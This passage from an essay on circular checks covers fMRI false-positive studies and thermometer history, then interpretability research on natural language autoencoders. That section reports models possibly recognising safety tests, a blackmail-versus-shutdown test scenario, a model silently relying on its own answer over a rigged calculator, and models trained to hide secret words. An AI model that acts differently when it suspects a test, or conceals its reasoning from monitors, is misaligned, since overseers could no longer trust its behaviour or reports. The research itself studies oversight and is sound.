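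The theory does not undermine the experiments as a whole, either. Scientists had only their senses to rely on before anyone proposed it, and it gives no reason to think that those senses usually mislead them. It therefore gives them little reason to trust observation in general more or less than before.

The theory does suggest where observation is likely to fail. Like the woman reaching for a cup in a dim room, a researcher who strains to see a faint spot on a slide, and expects to find one, will make an estimate that stays close to her prediction. She can guard against this by asking a colleague to examine the slides without telling him which ones should have spots. When she reads a large number on a digital display, the input is clear, so her expectations will make little difference to what she sees.

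## Brain imaging's check on its own statistics

Most findings about the brain come from statistical tests, so a fault in the tests can produce false findings even when the observations are accurate. In 2016, three researchers reported such a fault in the most widely used methods of brain imaging. They used statistics to find it, which seems circular in a way that would make the check worthless.

### From a scan to a claim of activity

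Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes when nearby neurons become more active. The scanner divides the head into voxels, small boxes a few millimetres wide, and measures a signal from each every few seconds. If a volunteer alternately looks at photographs and rests, a computer can test whether the signal in each voxel rises and falls with the photographs. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the photographs have no effect on that voxel's signal.

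A human brain fills about 60,000 voxels. If researchers call a voxel active whenever its p-value is below 0.001, noise alone should give them about 60 "active" voxels, so they need to correct for the number of tests. They usually try to hold the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain, to 5 percent. They could do this by dividing 0.05 by 60,000 and accepting only p-values below about 0.0000008. But neighbouring voxels tend to vary together, so this threshold is stricter than necessary and hides many real effects.

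Many researchers look for clusters instead:

1. They keep the voxels that pass a fairly easy threshold, such as p < 0.01 or p < 0.001.
2. They group adjoining voxels into clusters.
3. They discard any cluster that is too small. The cut-off is the size that noise would reach somewhere in the brain only 5 percent of the time.

The difficulty is working out how large a cluster can arise from noise alone. "Parametric" methods calculate this from a mathematical model of the noise, while a permutation test estimates it from the scans themselves. To compare two groups of people, a computer shuffles the people between the groups thousands of times and records the largest cluster after each shuffle. A cluster in the real comparison counts as significant only if it is larger than 95 percent of the recorded clusters.

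### A dead salmon looks at photographs

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated what can happen without a correction. They put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

Using a threshold of p < 0.001 and requiring at least three adjoining voxels, the researchers found a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. When they applied two standard corrections, no significant voxels remained, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5 to 25 percent.

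The study won an Ig Nobel Prize and, according to the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, changed how researchers think about corrections. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 41 percent of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 reported no formal correction.

The researchers could be sure without statistics that the clusters were false, because the dead salmon wasn't thinking about emotions. But testing one fish can't show whether a correction's true error rate matches its stated error rate. A correction with a true error rate of 5 percent would leave no clusters in 95 out of 100 dead salmon, and one with an error rate of 30 percent would leave none in 70. A single scan with no clusters is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with the better correction.

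### Resting brains analysed as if they were working

To measure the error rate, researchers needed many scans in which there was no effect to find. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) used scans that other scientists had already made public. They came from 499 healthy people in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu who had lain in a scanner without a task.

The researchers invented timetables for tasks that nobody had performed, such as ten seconds of activity followed by ten seconds of rest. They used the three most common software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, to search for brain activity that followed these timetables. In other analyses, they randomly divided healthy people into two groups and used the software to search for a difference between the groups. They ran 3 million group analyses, 1,000 for each combination of settings, and counted how many produced at least one false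 positive.

If a method works as intended, about 50 of every 1,000 analyses should contain a false positive, though the count will usually vary between 37 and 63 by chance. The table gives the rates the researchers found. The ranges for parametric clusters come from *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (2017), in which Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain one of the packages, summarised the published results.

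| Method | Promised rate | Usual rate found |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric, single voxels | 5% | 5% or less |
| Parametric, clusters at p < 0.001 | 5% | 5–15% |
| Parametric, clusters at p < 0.01 | 5% | 15–40% |
| Permutation test, two random groups | 5% | about 5% |

The worst combination of settings produced false positives in 70 percent of analyses. An earlier paper from the same work, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, also tested a popular rule of thumb that accepts any cluster of 80 cubic millimetres or more at p < 0.001. The larger of the salmon's two clusters would just have passed this rule. With most of the software, the rule gave a false positive in 50 to 90 percent of analyses.

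The main cause was a wrong assumption about noise. The parametric methods assumed that the correlation between the noise in two voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so noise forms large clusters more often than the model predicts. Cox and colleagues got a better fit by mixing the bell curve with a slower decline:

correlation at distance r = a × exp(−r²/2b²) + (1 − a) × exp(−r/c).

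Suppose a is 0.5, b is 5 mm and c is 10 mm. At 5 mm, the bell curve and the mixture both give a correlation of 0.61. At 20 mm, the bell curve gives 0.0003 and the mixture gives 0.07, about 200 times as much. A lenient threshold in the first step produces large clusters, which extend over the distances where the bell curve underestimates the correlation most.

### How many studies were affected

The original article said that the results called into question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, and newspapers repeated the number. But this was an estimate of the entire fMRI literature, and many of those studies had not used the faulty methods. The authors corrected the sentence within weeks to refer to "a number of" studies and to weakly significant results. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols wrote that he regretted the figure and made a rough estimate of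 his own. He started with 40,000 papers and multiplied by the proportion that contained original data (0.80), corrected for multiple tests (0.59), used clusters (0.79) and set the threshold at 0.01 or easier (0.24):

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

He estimated by the same method that another 13,000 papers had used no correction. In 2018 he and his colleagues revised the estimate for the worst setting to about 2,500 out of 23,000 studies.

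A study that used a faulty method may still have reached the right conclusion. Suppose that half of all studies look for an effect that exists, and that the method detects it 80 percent of the time. A positive result then has a 94 percent chance of being right if the method's false-positive rate is 5 percent, and a 73 percent chance if the rate is 30 percent. Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2016), in *Which Findings from the Functional Neuroimaging Literature Can We Trust?*, reanalysed data from real tasks to see which clusters survived a different correction that limits the proportion of false findings. All but one survived at the stricter threshold of 0.001. At 0.01, clusters survived reliably only if their original corrected p-values were 0.00001 or less.

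### The developers' reply

Cox's team repeated some of the analyses and agreed that the bell curve was wrong. But in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), Cox, Chen and colleagues called the article's conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because it had emphasised the worst result. They pointed out that the permutation test was also bad by that standard, since its error rate reached 40 percent in some analyses of one group's average response. In *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson conceded that highlighting the 70 percent figure had given too pessimistic a view.

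Eklund's team had found a 15-year-old programming error in AFNI because the code was public, and the press gave the error a lot of attention. Fixing it made little difference, lowering the false-positive rate in one comparison only from 31.0 to 27.1 percent.

In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) defended the theory behind SPM. (This is the same Friston who developed the theory of prediction error.) They said the mathematics was only ever an approximation for high thresholds, so its failure at low ones was well known and unsurprising. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it helps less with the thousands of papers that had used the low threshold anyway.

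The dispute was mostly about how to describe the fault. Both sides agreed that the lenient threshold produced too many false positives, and Cox's team changed AFNI's noise model and added a permutation test. Other researchers kept using the resting scans to test new methods, as in *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging cluster analysis* (2020).

### Why the check could fail

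The check could show that the software was wrong because the right answer did not depend on it. Nobody had performed the invented tasks, and the groups were chosen at random. If a method with a stated false-positive rate of about 5% reports a difference between random groups in 300 out of 1,000 analyses, instead of about 50, the method is faulty.

Researchers had previously tested their methods mainly on simulated noise. This test is much weaker if the simulation is based on the same bell curve as the method, because any error in that assumption affects both. Real scans contain whatever noise brains and scanners produce, including kinds that no programmer has thought of.

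Eklund's team still had to rely on statistics, but not on the part they were testing. They counted false positives and compared the count with the number expected from simple probability theory. Neither step uses a model of how noise spreads through the brain, so the count would be right even if every such model were wrong. They also trusted their computers, their records and the random division into groups.

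The check can reveal only false positives. A program that never reported any activity would have a false-positive rate of zero. To find out how often a method misses real activity, researchers need scans in which they know activity is present.

### Was the right answer really "nothing"?

The most serious objection came from the psychologist Scott Slotnick, who argued that resting scans could not serve as examples of "nothing" because people at rest are still thinking and their brains are active. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that daydreams would matter only if their timing matched the invented task consistently across people. They had also randomly split people who had all performed the same real task into two groups, and had found the same rates of false positives. The slow decline in correlation appears even in scans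 of phantoms, which are test objects that contain no brain.

Flandin and Friston had a more specific worry, that Eklund's team had used the same timetable for everyone in an analysis. Anything that happened at the same point in every scan, such as the scanner settling down, could therefore look like a response. The permutation test had also found too many responses, which suggested that these signals really were in the data.

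Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, tested this by giving each person a different timetable. The false-positive rates did not fall. But many of the false clusters from Oulu lay near a large vein at the top of the head, where the signal tended to match the invented tasks, so the assumption that those scans contained no effect was not quite true. They trained a program to recognise and remove such disturbances, and the permutation test's error rate then fell to about 5 percent. The parametric method they tried on the cleaned scans still gave too many false positives.

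The comparisons between random groups never had this problem, because everyone has the vein and its effects cancel out. These comparisons are the best evidence in the original article, and the permutation test performed correctly on them from the start.

### Thermometers without a standard

Eklund's team eventually corrected the scans they had used to judge the software. The makers of early thermometers had to do something similar, but without knowing the right answer in even one case. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang tells their story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). According to a review of the same title on The Roots of Progress, they needed something that was always at the same temperature to mark their scales, but without a thermometer, it is hard to verify that anything is.

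Lecture slides from NYU list some of the fixed points people tried for thermometers in the eighteenth century, including the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars and the hottest water in which someone could hold a hand still. Boiling water was a better choice, but thermometers later helped show that its temperature varies with air pressure. A committee set up by the Royal Society in 1776 recommended a standard pressure for marking the boiling point. People had used boiling water to improve their thermometers, which then helped them improve their definition of the boiling point.

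These fixed points did not settle how to measure the temperatures in between. Suppose three thermometers, one filled with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. We would already have to know the temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly with it.

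Someone could detect the fault in a water thermometer by slowly heating it from the freezing point. The reading would go down, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test the other types. A thing can't have two temperatures at once, so thermometers of the same type ought to agree. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when they contained air of different densities. Regnault had found a fault in mercury thermometers without a perfect thermometer to compare them with, though he hadn't proved that air expands evenly.

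Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, people start from an imperfect position and use the results of their inquiry to correct it. Neurath's sailors do the same when they rebuild their ship at sea. Brain imaging fits this description well, since researchers used resting scans to find the fault in the software, then used a permutation test, which had done well on random groups, to help find the fault in the scans.

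Iteration does not always lead to the truth. Ordinary thermometers could not survive the heat of a pottery kiln, so the English potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the temperature by how much a piece of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang says each of their methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Such agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a mistaken assumption.

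The LessWrong post *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* takes Chang to hold that agreement among methods justifies measurements of temperature. The NYU slides quote a more cautious passage, in which Chang recommends coherentism, the view that beliefs support one another, as "a philosophy of progress, rather than justification". A later thermometer can be better than an earlier one because it gives more consistent readings or works over a wider range. A sceptic can accept this and still ask why consistent readings should be true.

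*Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2022) argues that successful measurement gives people some limited but true knowledge of the world, because the world constrains which procedures can succeed. This is plausible, since it would be remarkable for air thermometers with different contents to agree so closely if heat had no stable properties. But this is an inference from a success to its best explanation, and a sceptic who doubts all reasoning will doubt it too. Regnault's test also relied on a principle he didn't learn from a thermometer, that a thing can't have two temperatures at once.

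## A language model trained to describe its own activations

Regnault could judge his thermometers only by their readings, but researchers who study a language model can also record every number in its computation. A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. The network's layers represent text as activations, each a list of thousands of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these lists represent, partly to learn when people can trust a model's output. For example, a model might give a false reason for its answer, or behave well only because it has recognised a safety test.

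Someone who reads a model's internal states to decide whether to trust it can run into a circle in three places:

- The reader may be a copy of the model. A copy can share the model's faults, as a dipstick from the same workshop could share the fault in Roxanne's gauge.
- Another model may grade the reading. Models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, so the grader may approve an error that it would have made itself.
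- People may accept the reading because it matches what the model says. They are then relying on the model's word to test a tool that they wanted for testing the model's word.

Where none of these circles is present, researchers still have to use their own reasoning to interpret the result, as in any investigation. The third circle is the closest to Roxanne's mistake, and it defeats the purpose of the tool, which is most useful when its reading of the activations disagrees with the model's words. The first is a problem mainly for people who already suspect the model, because a copy's report alone can't reassure them, just as Hank's word alone couldn't properly reassure Bergmann's juror.

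### From numbers to English and back

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a tool that uses copies of a model to read the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it turns an activation into a few short passages of English. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow channel. Here the channel is ordinary text:

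1. The target model, which stays unchanged, processes some text. The researchers record its activation at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt asking it to explain the activation. The activation itself sits in the prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes an explanation.
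3. The reconstructor, a second copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only the explanation and produces a new list of numbers.
4. A program compares the new list with the original.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the two lists:

loss = average of ‖h − r‖²,

where h is the original activation and r is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by moving its output closer to the original. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, and training makes it more likely to write explanations that lead to good reconstructions.

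The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation).

For example, if always guessing the average gave a loss of 0.5 and the autoencoder had a loss of 0.15, the autoencoder would explain 70 percent of the variance. The autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60 to 80 percent.

The loss does not require an explanation to be true, or even readable. Without preparation, a copy of the target model writes nonsense, because it was never trained on inputs with an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries.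 After this preparation alone, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial writing style. In some early experiments without the preparation, the explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

Claude models also did much of the grading. Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and compared them with the original text, and other Claude graders looked for signs that the target had recognised a test. The first two circles are therefore present. The circularity in the grading is easier to check, because people can compare a claim with a text themselves. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand for signs of test recognition and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 percent of them.

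The two copies could also have developed a private code, in which words meant something different to the reconstructor than they do to us. To test for this, the researchers reworded explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But such codes can arise. Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five runs of standard training, the describer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor, which served as an independent check, couldn't use most of this wording, though it could still use the true claims.

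### Checks from outside the pair

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested several explanations with methods that could have shown them to be wrong, rather than relying on the reconstruction score.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's explanation of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. When they made the added difference large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new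 lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The target model was not trained to go along with the edited explanation, so this test could have failed. But a push derived from the word "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and pushed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random push had less effect. The result is fragile, though, because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear in the public version of the model.

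The most independent check came from a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five such conversations, the explanations kept mentioning the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. But the explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". The researchers guessed that someone had translated foreign questions into English for the training data and left the answers untranslated, and they found examples of this when they searched the data.

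These examples would be in the files even if no one had built a verbalizer, and a person can read them without Claude's help, so none of the three circles affects this check. The check confirms the researchers' guess about the cause of the fault, but it gives less support to the more specific suggestion in the explanations that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker.

In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the question, and it later outweighed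 one for "ends in 92". The explanations also referred to deception when the model gave its answer. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but does not show that the model was deceiving anyone.

### Does the model recognise a test?

Anthropic most wanted to use the tool where there was no training file to search. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which Claude could use to blackmail him. In one run, Claude did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the verbalizer produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If Claude had recognised the test, its good behaviour would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real situation.

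Nobody can directly check whether the model recognized that it was being tested, so the researchers changed the situation in three ways that should make recognition more or less likely and checked whether the readings changed too. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the grader found a reference to being tested in the explanation for any of those tokens.

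- They compared tests with real use. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a figure of 26 percent for a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1 percent for ordinary conversations.
- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from the pattern produced by a statement that it was undergoing testing. On all six tests they tried, the readings rose and fell as expected.
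- They had Claude rewrite the questions to sound more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. On all eleven tests, awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Counting a transcript as aware because of a single explanation in 50 could produce many false alarms, even if the grader rarely made mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 explanation in 100, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 39 percent of all transcripts. But it flagged less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations, so its error rate there must be below about 1 in 5,000. This is good evidence that the grader rarely finds references to tests where there are none, although it might make more mistakes on exam questions than on ordinary conversation.

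The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the readings showed less awareness than the model's own words did. The model expressed its suspicion in a small part of a very long answer, and the 50 random tokens usually fell outside that part. Even at tokens next to the suspicious remark, the explanations did not mention a test. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that the model has not recognised a test.

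### Invented details

The explanations contain many false claims about the target's input. In the rhyme experiment, the verbalizer quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims were accurate 64 percent of the time for general themes, 28 percent for named people and things, and 24 percent for details.

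Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the explanations had no support in the text or contradicted it. Even so, a separate model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

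A claim about an activation can be correct even when the text doesn't support it. For example, a description might correctly say that the model was about to write "rabbit" before the text had mentioned one. But a description that quotes a line that isn't in the text is still wrong about that line.

Anthropic's researchers advise people to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. They found that true claims recur more often than false ones. Checking for recurrence can expose random errors but not consistent ones, just as reading Roxanne's gauge twice won't reveal a stuck needle. If the verbalizer tends to describe models as suspicious, that theme will recur even where it is false.

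### Picking out a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score is the wrong measure of whether an explanation is true. A good reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to pick out the activation. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him without knowing what he did that night.

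Their main example is a two-part explanation. The first part is that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. People want to know about the second part, but the first may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

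One of Anthropic's own experiments seems to count against this. Deleting true claims from explanations made the reconstructions worse than deleting false ones did, so the score has some connection with truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. They also point out that false claims on a related subject helped the reconstructor more than unrelated ones did. This is to be expected if the score rises with closeness to the subject, and true claims are usually the closest.

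Zhang and Turner provide stronger support for the objection. They trained an autoencoder on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, but told Claude to make every statement in the preparatory summaries false. After the main training, this autoencoder explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for an autoencoder trained with ordinary summaries. Another Claude model judged 99.3 percent of the claims from the autoencoder trained with false summaries to be wrong. The ordinary autoencoder was not much more accurate, as its share of correct claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during the main training. The false explanations usually still quoted the last token correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of the information it needed.

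The same study also tested a version in which every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but the main training removed it completely within 100 steps. Space in an explanation is limited, and a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor. The score therefore discourages empty remarks, but it still allows false ones if they vary with the activation in a way that the reconstructor can learn.

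*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether explanations that identify an activation also describe it correctly. Denamganaï used the reconstructor of a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to turn explanations back into activations, then checked which came closest to the real one. The activation's own explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then altered a single claim in the explanation, such as changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60 percent of the time, with a margin of error that included the 50 percent expected from guessing. On average, changing one claim moved the reconstruction 0.06 degrees away from the activation, while lightly rewording the explanation without changing its meaning moved it 1.78 degrees.

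The first result is solid, but the second is harder to interpret because Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93 percent of the claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already wrong, there was no reason for it to do better than "copyright". The 60 percent figure may therefore understate how well the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones. Dingeto's test did not assume that the original explanations were true. He reversed individual claims in explanations from a released autoencoder and found that only about 2 percent of them made a clear difference to the reconstruction. He considers the 2 percent figure an underestimate, because his test also missed most cases in which he knew that the activation contained the information.

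Šekrst and Geld are right about the score. Their objection is much weaker against the findings about the rhyme, the foreign languages and the calculator, because those rest on other evidence. They accept this, but they also object that such evidence is missing where people most need the tool. Researchers can check an explanation of a strange habit by searching the training data, but they usually have nothing to search when they suspect that a model is hiding a goal or has recognised a test.

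On this view, Anthropic's three manipulations show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. The state might represent the artificial tone of the prompt or the layout of an exam question, and the verbalizer might wrongly describe it as a suspicion of being tested. The second manipulation makes the layout explanation less likely, because the researchers derived the push from a statement about testing and left the questions unchanged. It is hard to rule out, though, that the state just represents the topic of testing. A model can do that without believing that it is being tested. In one set of 50 real conversations, the grader counted two as aware, and both were discussions about designing tests, so the readings had apparently picked up the topic.

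Šekrst and Geld propose that explanations should separate the words that identify a state from the claims about what it does, and that those claims should count as hypotheses until someone has tested them. As an easy first test, they suggest editing the claim and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the result stays the same, the score does not support the claim. If it changes, researchers can shift the model's activation by the difference, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. They can also practise on models in which they have planted a hidden goal, since they already know the right answer.

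### The activation's information or the reader's own

A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own, so a true statement it produces might not come from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, investigated this with two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT. They call information privileged if people can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model and reading its answers.

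The researchers began with questions that others had used to show that verbalizers work, such as what currency a country uses. With the open model Llama 3, the verbalizer LIT answered 64 percent correctly from the activations. Llama 3 also got 64 percent when given only the original text, so success on these questions was not evidence that the verbalizer had revealed anything beyond the text.

Li and colleagues then invented some people and trained a target model on their biographies. The verbalizer had not been trained on them, so it could get the facts only from the target's activations. When people's countries matched what their names suggested, LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 3 percent when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people before training the target, and to zero when they used made-up facts. The verbalizer had apparently been guessing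 from the names. In a reversed experiment, only the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts, and it still answered correctly 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the question.

Some of these failures may have occurred because the target's activations contained little information about the facts. A simple classifier trained to find the facts in those activations got only 18 to 38 percent right. But the reversed experiment shows that a verbalizer can present information from its own weights as if it came from the target.

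These experiments did not include natural language autoencoders, whose verbalizers are harder to test in this way. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and contains nearly all the same information, so a true statement could come from either. Changing the target after making the copy avoids this problem. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used verbalizers made for the original models to read models that had been further trained to keep a secret word. Where the text was identical for models with different secrets, the verbalizer still named the right word at 12 to 25 percent of positions, although neither the text nor its own training could have supplied it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered most of the secret words by reading the difference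 between the changed model's activations and the original's.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. They phrased each question in 32 ways. The model nearly always did better when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations, explanations and judgments all came from copies of one model, but the correct answers came from records of who had written the texts and when, so agreement between the copies could not by itself make the judgments look accurate.

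A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so the clues were in the text. The explanations revealed information that the smaller model had encoded but could not report when prompted.

### Rewarding true claims

Since the reconstruction score doesn't reward truth, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward that does. For a short final phase of training, another language model compared the verbalizer's claims with the text, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. The explanations became considerably more accurate. But a verbalizer can also avoid false claims by saying very little, and when the researchers used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

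The new reward covers only claims that a reader can check against the text. To test whether explanations of activations also reveal why a model did something, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again. If its answer changed, the mark had misled it. They could then check whether the explanation of an activation from the first attempt revealed this.

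This test lets researchers establish a fact about the cause of an answer without the verbalizer, something Šekrst and Geld found missing. Scores rose early in training and then stopped improving, and no change to the method helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, partly because Karvonen and colleagues found that readings of activations did not help predict how a model would respond to an altered prompt.

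## Interpretability tools tested against known answers

Roxanne could check her gauge without a dipstick by draining the tank, pouring in ten litres from a measuring can and reading the gauge. She would notice a wrong reading because she would already know how much was in the tank. Researchers can test a tool that reads a model's activations in the same way, by trying it on questions whose answers they already know. This avoids the circularity, but they still have to ask how far the result applies to other questions, since a gauge that is right at ten litres may be wrong at forty.

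### Planted answers

The surest way to know what a network does is to build it by hand. A programmer can set the weights of a small network so that it carries out a short algorithm, such as one that sorts a list of letters. If an interpretability tool's output doesn't match that algorithm, the tool is wrong. But these networks are far smaller and tidier than networks trained on text, so success on them is only weak evidence that a tool works on a large language model.

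Researchers can also train an existing model to behave in a way they have chosen. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to find out whether a model can describe how it makes decisions. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. "Macbeth" always chose between condos, for example, and "Thor" between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and a computer gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

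score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where the a's are the option's attributes on a common scale and the w's are the weights. To take just two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −60 and natural light a weight of +80. A condo with 0.9 for height and 0.5 for light scores −54 + 40 = −14. One with 0.2 and 0.3 scores −12 + 24 = 12, so Macbeth takes the darker condo with the lower ceiling.

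The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and calculated from these which weights the models were using. These were close to the planted weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those in use was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not trained on the choices, it was 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. When the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

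This test is much better than asking a man whether he is honest, which Reid thought ridiculous, because the questions were specific, the models could have got them wrong, and the researchers checked the answers against a record of choices. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may instead have taught the models a description of Macbeth along with his preferences.

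The result also does not carry over to everything that models report about themselves. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers, some of which were correct and some invented. They measured the AUC, the chance that a model expressed more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, but the models' AUC was between 0.28 and 0.36. The models were like the knaves on Barnett's island, and someone who knew this could make some use of their confidence by reversing it. But the only way to learn this was to test the models on questions with known answers.

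### Models with a secret

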